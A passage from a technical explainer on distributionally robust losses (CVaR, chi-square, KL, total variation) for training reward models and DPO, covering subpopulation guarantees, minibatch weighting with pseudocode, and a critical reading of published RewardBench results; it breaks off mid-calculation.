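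Fixing τ and fixing ρ have different effects during training. If the reward model improves until every loss in the batch halves, a KL ball of fixed radius ρ still gives the same weights, because τ halves too. With τ fixed at 1, pair ten's weight would fall from 0.380 to 0.211. With a fixed temperature, the objective therefore approaches the average loss as the model improves, and the weights are extreme early in training if the first losses are large. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies the fixed-radius form directly to language models, with a KL ball around the data distribution and the DPO loss as the pair loss.

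### At temperature 1, the exponential loss of boosting

The pair loss has a special relationship with tilting. Since ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)), raising e to the loss gives 1 + e^(−m), and at τ = 1 the tilted loss is

log(1 + mean of e^(−m_i)).

The logarithm doesn't affect which reward model is best, so training with KL tilting at τ = 1 is equivalent to minimizing the mean of e^(−m) over preference pairs. This is the exponential loss of boosting, a method that builds a strong classifier by adding weak ones in sequence, each trained with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones misclassified.

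Tilting removes the upper limit that the average loss puts on each pair's push. At τ = 1, multiplying by the tilted weight cancels the denominator of σ(−m) and leaves a push proportional to e^(−m). A pair with a margin of −10 then pushes almost 3,000 times as hard as one with a margin of −2, compared with 1.14 times under the average loss. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, one pair with a margin of −10 adds 0.22 to the mean of e^(−m), as much as 22,000 pairs with a margin of 0. Duchi and Namkoong state that, in general, a KL worst case is finite only if the mean of e^(loss/τ) is finite for some τ. A finite dataset always satisfies this condition, but a few pairs may determine the result.

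On the ten-pair batch at τ = 1, pair ten supplies 61% of the total push. Pair nine supplies 23%, slightly less than its 24% under the average loss, even though tilting increases its weight.

Reversed labels have a milder effect on the tilted loss than on CVaR in one respect. Take the earlier example of randomly reversed labels and a single margin m for every pair, now with a share p of the labels reversed. Setting the derivative of the tilted loss to zero gives (1 − p)e^(−m) = p e^(m/τ), so

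m = τ/(1 + τ) × log((1 − p)/p).

With 10% of labels reversed, the best margin at τ = 1 is 1.10, half its value under the average loss. Tilting shrinks the margin, but the model still prefers the better answer at any fixed temperature, whereas under CVaR at α = 0.2 it does not. This result depends on fixing the temperature rather than the radius. A KL ball with a fixed radius of 0.511 or more contains a weighting that puts half the weight on the reversed pairs, which makes the best margin zero. The chi-square ball contains such a weighting once ρ reaches 0.889.

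### The four balls at the same size

Radii of different divergences aren't comparable, so each ball in the table has the size at which its worst-case weighting moves 0.2 of the total weight on the ten-pair batch. The resulting settings are α = 0.8 for CVaR, ρ = 0.2 for total variation, ρ = 0.141 for chi-square and τ = 1.59 for KL.

| Ball | How the weight depends on the loss | Pair 9 | Pair 10 (hardest) | Does it drop easy pairs? |
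|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Equal above a threshold, zero below it | 0.125 | 0.125 | Yes, all outside the hardest fraction α |
| Total variation | Unchanged, except that the hardest pair gains what the easiest lose | 0.100 | 0.300 | Yes, the easiest fraction ρ |
| Chi-square | Straight line, stopping at zero | 0.166 | 0.234 | Only at large radii (above 0.96 on this batch) |
| KL | Exponential | 0.150 | 0.250 | No, although their weights can become tiny |

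Pair nine gets its largest weight under chi-square at this size, but the pair with the reversed label gets even more. Hashimoto and colleagues chose chi-square because it is straightforward to optimize, and they report that it did better than other f-divergence balls in their experiments. Those experiments used simulated users and text autocompletion rather than preference pairs.

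## What a worst-case loss guarantees for an unrecorded subpopulation

A worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss of any unrecorded group whose distribution lies within the uncertainty ball. The bound follows from a short argument about weights, and most of the dispute is about how useful it is.

### From a share of the data to a limit on its loss

Suppose questions in some dialect make up 20% of a dataset of n preference pairs, and no label marks them. Their mean loss is a weighted loss Σ q_i ℓ_i, with a weight of 1/(0.2n) on each dialect pair and zero on every other pair. That weight is five times an equal share, which is exactly the cap under CVaR at α = 0.2, so the adversary could choose this weighting. Since the adversary picks the weighting with the highest loss, CVaR can't be lower than the mean loss on the dialect pairs. For every subpopulation that makes up at least a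 fraction α of the data,

mean loss of the subpopulation ≤ CVaR at level α.

The guarantee depends only on the subpopulation's share of the pairs. A topic or a kind of annotator could define the subpopulation, and the developer need not know that it exists. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) shows that the worst-case average loss over all subpopulations with a share of at least α equals CVaR. The hardest 20% of the pairs are a subpopulation with a share of 20%, so no smaller upper bound could hold for every subpopulation of at least that share.

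Because pair losses are never negative, the average loss also limits how badly a group can do: a group that makes up a share α of the data can't have a mean loss above the average loss divided by α. In the ten-pair batch, this limits the mean loss of any two pairs to 2.56, while CVaR limits it to 1.72. Robust training directly minimizes this tighter limit.

If a group's share of the pairs is only half of α, its mean loss can be up to twice the CVaR. A group with no pairs in the dataset has no protection. The guarantee applies to the collected pairs and carries over to new ones only if the dataset is large enough. Training also has to bring the CVaR down, because a high CVaR still allows a group's mean loss to be high.

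### The radius each ball needs

Any ball that contains these weightings gives the same kind of guarantee. Equal weights on a fraction α of the pairs mean a ratio of 1/α on those pairs and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is

α f(1/α) + (1 − α) f(0).

Putting in the three functions gives

- total variation: α × ½(1/α − 1) + (1 − α) × ½ = 1 − α
- chi-square: α × ½(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) × ½ = ½(1/α − 1)
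- KL: α × [(1/α) log(1/α) − 1/α + 1] + (1 − α) = log(1/α).

Some subpopulations include a pair only partly, for example when only some of the annotators who would judge it belong to the group. Their ratios lie between 0 and 1/α, and because f is convex, their divergence is no larger than that of a subpopulation with the same share α that includes each pair entirely or not at all.

| Ball | Setting for a share of α | 50% | 20% | 10% | Worst case on the ten-pair batch at 20% |
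|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | level α | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.720 |
| Chi-square | ρ = ½(1/α − 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.782 |
| KL | ρ = log(1/α) | 0.693 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 1.923 |
| Total variation | ρ = 1 − α | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.046 |
| Chi-square, radius of Hashimoto and colleagues | ρ = ½(1/α − 1)² | 0.5 | 8 | 40.5 | 2.127 |

CVaR gives the lowest limit because the other balls also contain weightings that no subpopulation of that share could have. For example, the total variation ball contains a weighting that puts 0.9 on pair ten.

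The formulas also give the smallest subpopulation share that a given radius covers. A chi-square ball of radius ρ covers subpopulations with a share of at least 1/(1 + 2ρ), and a KL ball covers shares of at least e^(−ρ). At ρ = 0.1, these minimum shares are 83% and 90%. A smaller group may still gain weight, as pair nine did at that radius, but the coverage argument no longer applies to it.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², or ½(1/α − 1)² in the convention used here, since they define chi-square without the ½. When α is below one half, this radius is larger than necessary by a factor of 1/α − 1. Their proof replaces every pair's deviation from a ratio of 1 with the largest possible deviation, 1/α − 1, but only a fraction α of the pairs can reach it. When α is above one half, the replacement is invalid and the radius is too small to cover the group.

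At a subpopulation share of 20%, the paper's radius is 8 instead of 2, which lets the adversary put all the weight on the hardest pair in a batch of ten. The paper's training formula already doubles the radius, so it becomes 16, enough to cover any subpopulation with a share of about 3%.

Later papers still use the larger radius. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses it to prove that the worst group loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-square worst case, and *Contextures* (2025) repeats those inequalities. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the formula (1/α − 1)² in models that predict the time until an event occurs. The guarantee holds in each case, but a developer who wants to protect groups of 20% trains on a much smaller and harder set of pairs than necessary.

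### Repeated training when badly served users leave

The 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues gives a reason to want such a guarantee even if the average loss is all a company cares about today. In their model, a company retrains its system in rounds on data from its current users. The expected number of users in a group changes by the rule

next count = current count × fraction who stay + new arrivals,

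where the fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proves that when a system repeatedly minimizes average loss, one of two groups can shrink even if both start out equal in size and equally well served. In its simplest example, everyone in one group has the value 1 and everyone in the other has −1. The system outputs a single number, and a user's loss is the squared distance to it. With equal groups, the average loss is lowest at 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. Suppose users stay with probability e^(−loss), equal numbers of new users join each group, and one group is 1% larger than usual while the other is 1% smaller. The best output moves to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.980 and raises the other's to 1.020. After one round of departures and arrivals, the groups are about 1.1% above and below their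 usual size. The gap grows by around a tenth each round at first, and the system drifts until it serves only one group.

The balance would be stable if the same fraction of users stayed when their loss was 1, but retention fell at least 15% less steeply around that loss. If the loss is the absolute distance, the best output jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group is larger, and no retention rule can stabilize the balance.

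Robust training provably keeps a group's share of users above a chosen minimum if the worst-case loss is low enough in every round and the group's share of new arrivals is above that minimum. This condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulation with two clusters of users and a linear classifier, training on the average loss usually ruined the minority's accuracy after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept it at about 80%.

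Their other experiment tested text completion, using simple models that predict the next word from the previous one. They trained the models on mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each mixture, they trained one model on the average loss and one on the chi-square loss. Paid online workers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects on a virtual keyboard, with one of the ten models suggesting words. Each combination of model and dialect had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing.

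Hashimoto and colleagues fed these answers into the simulation of users leaving and arriving. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slight losses for the majority. However, the researchers assigned the dialects to workers regardless of how they spoke. The experiment is decent evidence that a robust loss can help a dialect without using dialect labels in training, but weaker evidence about user departures, which were simulated.

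### When hard pairs come from every group

Suppose a dataset has five groups of equal size, and the reward model has a margin of 2 on 80% of all pairs and −2 on the other 20%. The average loss is 0.527, and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.127, which is an upper bound on each group's mean loss. If all the hard pairs belong to one group, that group's mean loss is 2.127 and the bound is exact. If the hard pairs are spread evenly over the groups, every group has a mean loss of 0.527 and the bound is about four times that. The losses are the same in both cases, so training gives the same weights.

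In the evenly spread case no group is neglected, and the extra weight goes to the hard pairs within each group, including any mislabelled ones. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the limit to be tight when members of a group have similar losses and loose when their losses vary widely. At worst, training concentrates on the highest-loss members of a group that is doing well on average. The limit still holds, and Hashimoto and colleagues found it nearly tight in some of their examples, but they advise against using the method for decisions on loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the worst-off pairs may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

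Duchi and colleagues call the ordinary worst case "frequently too conservative" and propose averaging out the label noise before taking the worst case. Suppose the hard pairs in the evenly spread case arise because, on every pair, one annotator in five disagrees with the model. Averaging over many annotators gives each pair a loss of 0.527, so the worst case over pairs is also 0.527. This requires either several judgements per pair, which most preference datasets don't keep, or an assumption that similar pairs have similar losses.

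### Low loss and correct ranking

The guarantee is about the pair loss, but a developer usually wants the reward model to rank answers correctly. A wrongly ranked pair has a loss above log 2, or 0.693, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs in a covered subpopulation is at most CVaR/0.693. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the CVaR must be at most 0.069, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.6 on each of the hardest pairs. Few reward models are likely to achieve that on data where annotators disagree. The ten-pair batch has a CVaR of 1.72, which puts the bound above 100%, so it doesn't limit the share of wrongly ranked pairs.

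If each pair has a loss of 1 when the model ranks it wrongly and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss is a worst-case error rate. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that CVaR at level α is then the smaller of 1 and the overall error rate divided by α. A reward model that ranks 5% of all pairs wrongly therefore has an error rate of at most 25% on any group that makes up 20% of the pairs. Because CVaR here depends only on the overall error rate, the model with the fewest errors overall also has the lowest worst case, and a robust loss can't improve on it by this measure.

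Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by choosing a model at random for each prediction. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and at most one of them is wrong on any example. The chance of an error is then at most 0.2 on any example, so the CVaR at 10% is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model with 90% accuracy. A majority vote of the same five models would be right on every example, so this case supports combining models more than choosing between them at random.

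### Why a flexible model may rank pairs the same way

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a broader version of the accuracy result, for balls based on f-divergences. They also found that, for the losses developers train on, including the logistic loss, robust training leads to the same classifier as training on the average loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

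Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a model scores B higher. Swapping the two scores gives the lower loss to the 70% and the higher loss to the 30% who prefer B. The adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so the swap can't raise the worst case. The best robust model therefore either prefers A or scores the two answers equally.

The guarantee is limited for a minority of annotators with different preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer the other answer. Under the average loss, the best margin in favour of A is log(70/30), or 0.85, which gives a mean loss of 0.357 for the majority and 1.204 for the minority. Under CVaR at α = 0.3, the best margin is zero, and both groups have a loss of 0.693. This nearly halves the minority's loss, but the model scores the two answers equally instead of ranking them as the minority would.

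For less flexible models, Hu and colleagues show that a solution of robust training also solves ordinary training with a loss that grows faster on hard examples. The exponential loss that comes from KL tilting at τ = 1 is one such loss. They conclude that robust training mostly makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers.

One experiment tested robust training with a KL ball, using linear classifiers on eight datasets. It measured the error after an adversary changed the proportions of recorded categories, such as the classes in the data. The radius was the same in testing as in training, so the training was supposed to cover these changes. Robust training without categories had a lower error than the average loss in only two of twelve comparisons. Robust training in which the adversary could reweight only whole categories had a lower error than the average loss in eleven. On a letter-recognition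 dataset, the errors were 36.6% for the average loss, 34.7% for robust training without categories and 22.5% for robust training with them.

Their remedy needs recorded groups, which preference datasets rarely have. They suggest that the time or place of collection could define the groups instead. A developer might similarly use the source of each prompt.

There are two good replies to Hu and colleagues' theory. First, a reward model has limited data and capacity, so it may have to choose between fitting one kind of prompt and another. A steeper loss can then change which answers it prefers, as it did for the linear classifier in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. Second, the language model trains against the score itself, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different language models. Neither reply shows that the difference helps the minority, and Hu and colleagues'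 experiments suggest that it may not.

### Weights on pairs that the model already fits

A model with enough parameters can rank every training pair correctly, and then the weights on those pairs may stop mattering. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies every method that repeatedly assigns weights to examples and then lowers the weighted loss. ERM (empirical risk minimization) is training on the average loss.

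For a linear model with the logistic loss and more parameters than examples, all methods whose example weights settle at positive values provably end up at the same classifier, the one with the largest minimum margin for a given size of the parameters.

Upweighting a pair matters less as training continues because the pair loss has an exponential tail. At large margins, the gradient with respect to a pair's margin m is roughly its weight times e^(−m) in size. If one pair has five times the weight of another, their gradients are equal once the heavier pair's margin is larger by log 5, or about 1.6. That difference is substantial when margins are around 2, but it becomes negligible if training continues indefinitely and all margins grow without limit.

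Tilting with a fixed temperature meets the condition on the weights, because its weights become equal again as the losses approach zero. CVaR doesn't obviously meet it, since it gives the easy pairs zero weight at each step.

Zhai and colleagues trained a model with the squared loss on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Minimizing the average loss, the loss with fixed group weights, and the worst-case loss over groups all led to the same parameters. Adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters did not separate the three methods. A penalty a hundred times larger did, but the model then no longer fitted the training data.

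Reward models seldom reach this point, since they usually train for a single pass over the data and contradictory judgements on similar pairs keep the losses well above zero. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes long training and covers only linear and extremely wide networks. They also cite earlier studies in which reweighting did little better than the average loss on realistic benchmarks, even when training stopped early. Those benchmarks did not test reward models, so they only give reason to expect little from reweighting there.

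If a developer trains for long enough to fit every pair, Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tail of the loss so that it falls as a power of the margin m. With a tail of 1/m, for example, the size of the gradient is proportional to 1/m². A pair with five times the weight then has a margin √5 (about 2.2) times as large, and this ratio doesn't shrink as training continues.

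## Computing the weights in a minibatch

So far the ball has surrounded a whole dataset. Finding the worst-case weights over a million pairs would mean scoring all of them before every training step, so in practice the ball surrounds a minibatch, the few pairs drawn for one step. Levy and colleagues analysed this shortcut for CVaR and chi-square, and Mandal and colleagues adopted it for reward models and DPO.

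### One training step

```
draw n pairs at random
m    = r(chosen) - r(rejected)       # n margins
loss = log(1 + exp(-m))              # n pair losses
q    = weights(loss)                 # solve the inner problem
take a gradient step on sum(q * loss), holding q constant
```

Danskin's theorem allows the last line to treat q as constant. Automatic differentiation software has to be told to do this, and omitting that instruction badly distorts the weights under KL. On the ten-pair batch at τ = 1, differentiating through the softmax would double pair ten's weight from 0.38 to 0.76 and give pair one a slightly negative weight, so its term in the update would push its loss up.

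Only the function that computes the weights differs between the balls.

```
CVaR(loss, alpha):
    left = 1
    for i from hardest pair to easiest:
        q[i] = min(1/(alpha*n), left)
        left = left - q[i]

KL(loss, tau):
    q = exp((loss - max(loss)) / tau)
    q = q / sum(q)

chi_square(loss, rho):
    low  = mean(loss) - std(loss)/sqrt(2*rho)
    high = max(loss)
    repeat 50 times:
        eta    = (low + high)/2
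        excess = max(loss - eta, 0)      # pair by pair
        if mean(excess^2) > (1 + 2*rho) * mean(excess)^2:
            high = eta                   # too concentrated
        else:
            low = eta
    q = max(loss - low, 0), divided by its sum

total_variation(loss, rho):
    q = 1/n for every pair
    left = rho
    for i from easiest pair to second hardest:
        d = min(q[i], left)
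        q[i] = q[i] - d
        q[hardest] = q[hardest] + d
        left = left - d
```

The chi-square routine searches for the threshold η at which the divergence of the weights equals the allowed radius. If all the losses are equal, it would divide zero by zero, so the code should return equal weights. A KL ball with a fixed radius ρ needs a similar search for the τ at which the divergence of the weights equals ρ.

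Mandal and colleagues solve the inner problem with cvxpy, a general-purpose solver, which should give the same weights more slowly. Either way, computing the weights takes very little compute compared with running a language model on the pairs. At the end of training, they average the parameters over all steps if the reward model is linear, and otherwise keep the best model found.

### What sixteen pairs can support

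Mandal and colleagues list a batch size of 16 pairs per GPU. With so few pairs, the settings from the earlier sections produce quite uneven weights. The effective number of pairs, 1/Σ q_i², summarizes how uneven they are. It is 16 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single pair has all the weight.

| Weights on 16 pairs | Hardest pair | Second hardest | Pairs with zero weight | Effective number |
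|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 16 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 12 | 3.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.2625 | 0.0625 | 3 | 8.7 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.4 | 0.4625 | 0.0625 | 6 | 4.1 |

In a minibatch of 16 pairs, the tail at α = 0.1 holds 1.6 pairs, so each step depends on two pairs, and mostly on the hardest. With total variation, the hardest pair gets 4.2 times its uniform weight at ρ = 0.2 and 7.4 times at ρ = 0.4.

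For chi-square, the effective number of pairs is always n/(1 + 2ρ) if the batch is large enough for the divergence to reach the radius ρ. The largest possible divergence in a batch of 16 pairs is 7.5, so any larger radius puts all the weight on the hardest pair.

### Why the batch worst case comes out too low

Suppose a tenth of the pairs in a large dataset have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0. CVaR at α = 0.1 over the whole dataset is 2. About 19% of random batches of 16 contain no high-loss pairs, so their CVaR is 0. Another 33% contain exactly one, so their CVaR is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. The remaining batches have a CVaR of 2. The average over batches is 1.38, well below the full-dataset value.

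For every ball, the minibatch robust loss is on average no higher than the robust loss over the whole dataset. Averaged over all possible batches, the batch weights form one weighting of the whole dataset, which also lies inside the ball because the divergence is convex. An adversary with access to all the data could therefore choose this weighting, or one with a higher loss if one exists. The batch adversary can move weight between pairs in the same batch, but not from an easy batch to a hard one.

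In the example the average batch value rises to 1.70 with 64 pairs and 1.85 with 256, so the gap halves each time the batch size quadruples. Levy and colleagues prove that this is about as bad as it gets. For losses between 0 and B, the gap is at most a constant times

- B/√(αn) for CVaR
- B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) for a chi-square ball,

and two-valued losses like those in the example come close to these limits. When the losses are spread out smoothly, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead. If the losses in the example were spread evenly from 0 to 2, the gap at α = 0.1 would be only 0.06 with 16 pairs and 0.014 with 64. Real pair losses presumably lie somewhere in between.

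A gap in the value does no harm if the same model minimizes both versions, and experiments by Levy and colleagues suggest that this is often nearly true. They trained linear classifiers on the fixed features of neural networks, for 1,000 kinds of photograph (ImageNet) and for a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. On ImageNet with a chi-square penalty, batches of 50 to 5,000 all got within 2% of the best training loss in five passes over the data, while computing the weights on the full dataset took 180 passes. A batch of 10 got that close on ImageNet but never did on the digits. The robust models reduced the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5% to 27% and hardly worsened the average, though accuracy on that group barely changed. These problems are convex and have clean subgroups, so they are an easier test than a reward model with 16 pairs per batch.

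### The claimed bound for total variation

Mandal and colleagues state a similar result for total variation. In their lemma, the gap is at most

3B(1 + 2ρ) √((4 + log n)/n),

which shrinks like √(log n / n). From it they derive a convergence theorem for linear reward models: about 1/ε² steps, with batches of about 1/ε² pairs up to a logarithm, bring the robust loss within a multiple of ε of its minimum.

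The lemma gives no useful bound on the gap at the batch sizes people use. At n = 16 and ρ = 0.2 the bound is 2.7B, but the gap can't exceed B because the pair loss is never negative. The bound drops below B only at about 160 pairs.

The proof also wrongly bounds the root mean square of the weight ratios by their mean, which is never larger than the root mean square. The lemma itself fails for some data. For example, if one of 400,000 pairs has loss B and the others have zero loss, the worst case over the data at ρ = 0.2 is 0.2B. A batch of 10,000 misses the hard pair about 97.5% of the time, so the average gap is 0.195B, but the lemma would allow at most 0.153B. The gap is this large because total variation gives its extra weight to the single hardest pair, whose loss can't be estimated from a batch that doesn't contain it.

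Training with total variation in small batches minimizes a milder loss than the one over the dataset. In a batch of 16 at ρ = 0.2, a pair receives the extra 3.2 shares whenever the other 15 pairs are all easier. A pair with a higher loss than 99% of the data gets 3.8 times its equal share on average, and a pair with a higher loss than 95% gets 2.5 times. Pair nine gained nothing from total variation while pair ten was in the same batch, but pairs like it do gain over many random batches, because those batches often contain no harder pair.

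This also means that the same radius has different effects at different batch sizes. With 128 pairs and the same ρ, the weight on the pair with the largest loss is 26.6 times an equal share, while the average for the pair at the 5% mark falls from 2.5 times to 1.04. A larger batch is closer to the stated objective, but for total variation that may well be a reason to use a smaller one.

### Larger batches

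For CVaR and chi-square, by contrast, more pairs per step are clearly better. Mandal and colleagues train on a machine with eight GPUs. If each GPU solved for its own weights, the adversary would choose weights over 16 pairs. If the GPUs first exchanged their losses, which takes one number per pair, it would choose weights over 128, and CVaR at α = 0.1 would put its weight on about 13 pairs instead of two.

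Developers who lack the hardware to process a large batch at once can split it into pieces. Since the weights depend on all the losses, this takes one pass over the pieces to compute the losses and a second to compute the gradients. The first pass doesn't need to store anything for differentiation, so it adds much less compute than a full training step.

Larger minibatches also reduce the variance of the gradient under CVaR. Levy and colleagues show that with n pairs the variance is at most of order 1/(αn), as if the step averaged over αn pairs. No such bound holds for a chi-square ball. They construct cases in which the variance stays at least of order ρ however large the batch is.

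### Running estimates

Another way out is to remember the threshold between steps. Under the threshold version of CVaR, each pair whose loss exceeds η gets weight 1/(αn) and every other pair gets zero, whatever else is in the batch. After each step, with γ as a small step size, η moves:

η ← η + γ × (fraction of the batch above η / α − 1).

This is the rule of Fan and colleagues, applied to a batch and rescaled. A batch of easy pairs may now contribute no gradient, which is correct because it contains none of the hardest tenth of the data. However, guaranteed convergence is slower. In Levy and colleagues' analysis, the number of pair gradients needed grows as 1/α² with a running threshold and as 1/α with their best method, a tenfold difference at α = 0.1, ignoring constants. The threshold η can also lag behind the reward model. If the model improves faster than η falls, hardly any pair's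 loss exceeds η, and training stalls until η catches up.

The KL counterpart is a running average Z of e^(loss/τ), with each pair's weight set to e^(loss/τ)/(nZ). A softmax over the batch gives every batch a total weight of 1, whether its pairs are easy or hard. With Z = 2.21, its value on the ten-pair batch at τ = 1, a batch in which every margin is 2 would get a total weight of only 0.51.

Levy and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch to correct the small ones. The resulting gradients were so noisy that training converged more slowly than with ordinary batches.

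### A fixed temperature instead of a fixed radius

With a fixed radius, the adversary shifts as much weight as the radius allows, even when the losses are nearly equal. If sixteen losses all lie between 0.100 and 0.101, total variation at ρ = 0.2 still gives one of them 4.2 times the uniform weight. A softmax at τ = 1 would leave the weights almost equal.

Xu and colleagues define their robust DPO loss by a KL radius but train with a fixed temperature. They subtract the mean loss before taking the exponential, which has no effect once the weights are normalized to sum to 1. Their reported temperatures run from 0.1 down to 0.005, which is very low for losses as spread out as those in the ten-pair batch. At τ = 0.1, pair ten would get about 3,400 times the weight of pair nine. At the start of DPO, though, the model equals its reference, so every margin is 0 and the weights are equal at any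 temperature. The effect of a given τ therefore depends on how spread out the losses are, and a value that works for DPO with a small β could put nearly all the weight in a reward model's batch on a single pair.

For chi-square, the equivalent is a fixed penalty λ. As long as no weight reaches zero, the ratio of a pair's weight to an equal share is 1 + (loss − average loss)/λ. Levy and colleagues point out that developers rarely know the right ρ and may as well tune λ directly on validation data. The penalty also has better statistical properties than the ball, since its gap shrinks as 1/n and the variance of its gradient falls as the batch size grows.

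### What to log

The largest weight and the effective number of pairs are the obvious numbers to monitor, but how useful they are depends on the ball. Under CVaR and total variation, n and the setting determine both, as in the table, so checking them once before training is enough. Under KL with a fixed temperature, both change from step to step. If the effective number drifts towards 1, τ is too low for the current spread of losses, and the loss curve is usually jumpy as well.

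The plain average loss belongs in the log next to the robust one, because CVaR at α = 0.1 ignores 14 of 16 pairs at each step. If the robust loss falls while the average rises, the model is improving on its hardest pairs and getting worse on the others. It is a worse sign if the average loss climbs towards 0.693 while all the margins shrink towards zero, because the reward model is then learning to score both answers the same, as it did in the earlier example with 10% of labels reversed and α = 0.2.

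It also helps to save the identity and margin of the hardest pair in each batch so that someone can read a sample of them. Estimating the batch gap takes little compute if the losses on a few thousand held-out pairs are saved. The estimate is the difference between the worst-case loss over all the pairs and the average worst-case loss when they are split into random batches of 16. If the difference is large, training is minimizing a noticeably milder objective than its settings suggest.

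## Experiments with worst-case losses on preference data

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with total variation and chi-square balls, and Xu and colleagues trained language models with KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO. The robust reward models did about as well as ordinary ones at small radii and usually much worse at large radii. Robust DPO worked at far larger radii and often scored higher than ordinary DPO, although the ordinary DPO runs in those comparisons were weak.

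### Reward models trained on Unified-Feedback

Mandal and colleagues turned two small open chat models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, into reward models. They trained each for two epochs (passes over the data) on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which merges many public preference datasets. Each GPU processed 16 pairs per step. They took the other training settings from an earlier paper without further tuning.

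Their main test was RewardBench, whose 23 subsets fall into four categories. A reward model's score is the percentage of test pairs in which it rates the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50. The table gives the Gemma results with total variation, averaged over five runs. The last column weights the four categories equally and includes standard errors.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
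|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

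The best robust setting, ρ = 0.2, beats the average loss by 0.6 points. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, that could easily be chance. The gain on Reasoning is 4.6 points, about twice its standard error. The clearest change is a 2.5-point drop on Chat-Hard, about three and a half standard errors.

Chat-Hard consists mostly of pairs in which the worse answer looks better at first glance, for example because it is fluent but ignores part of the instruction. Ordinary reward models get many of these pairs wrong. A loss that concentrates on hard pairs may not help, because training pairs are often hard for other reasons, such as disagreement between annotators.

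With Mistral, no radius beat training on the average loss, which gave an average score of 79.3. The robust models averaged 77.6 at ρ = 0.1, 78.8 at ρ = 0.2 and 69.1 at ρ = 0.4. The Chat-Hard score fell from 61.4 with the average loss to 56.1 at ρ = 0.2. These are single runs, so the small differences in average score mean little, but the drop on Chat-Hard matches the Gemma results.

### One subset behind the reasoning gains

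Mandal and colleagues emphasize reasoning, where they report gains of 23.4, 3.1, 2.4 and 5.5 points on four of the seven subsets. These gains come from a single Gemma run at each radius. Each gain compares the baseline with the radius that did best on that subset, which was 0.4 for the first, 0.8 for the next two and 0.6 for the last. Picking the best of six radii for each subset would produce some gains even if the radius had no effect.

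The 23.4-point gain is on math-prm, a set of mathematics problems. The other six reasoning subsets are programming tasks, one per language. The published scores show that math-prm counts for half of the Reasoning category, and so an eighth of the overall average. Its rise from 47.7 to 71.1 at ρ = 0.4 adds 2.9 points to that average. The average rose by the same amount, from 71.7 to 74.6, so the changes on the other 22 subsets cancelled out.

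Math-prm is also very noisy. As the radius rose from 0.1 to 1.0, its scores were 55.5, 61.7, 71.1, 55.3, 66.2 and 70.9. In runs that left out part of the training data, radii of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gave 50.3, 71.8 and 50.6. A rise of about 20 points followed by an equal fall, across neighbouring radii, looks much more like chance than an effect of robustness.

The single-run scores also differ from the five-run averages. At ρ = 0.4 the single run scored 74.6 and the five runs averaged 61.0. At ρ = 1.0 the scores were 73.4 and 46.4. If each single run was one of the five, the other four averaged about 58 and 40, respectively. So at large radii, some runs train normally and most fail.

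Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance why robustness should help with reasoning. The gain across five runs at ρ = 0.2 may be real, but the evidence for a large effect comes from one noisy subset.

### Why training fails at larger radii

A rough calculation predicts where the failures should begin. The ordinary Gemma reward model agreed with the recorded preference on 76.5% of the Unified-Feedback test pairs. Suppose, for simplicity, that its margin is m on each of those pairs and −m on each of the other 23.5%.

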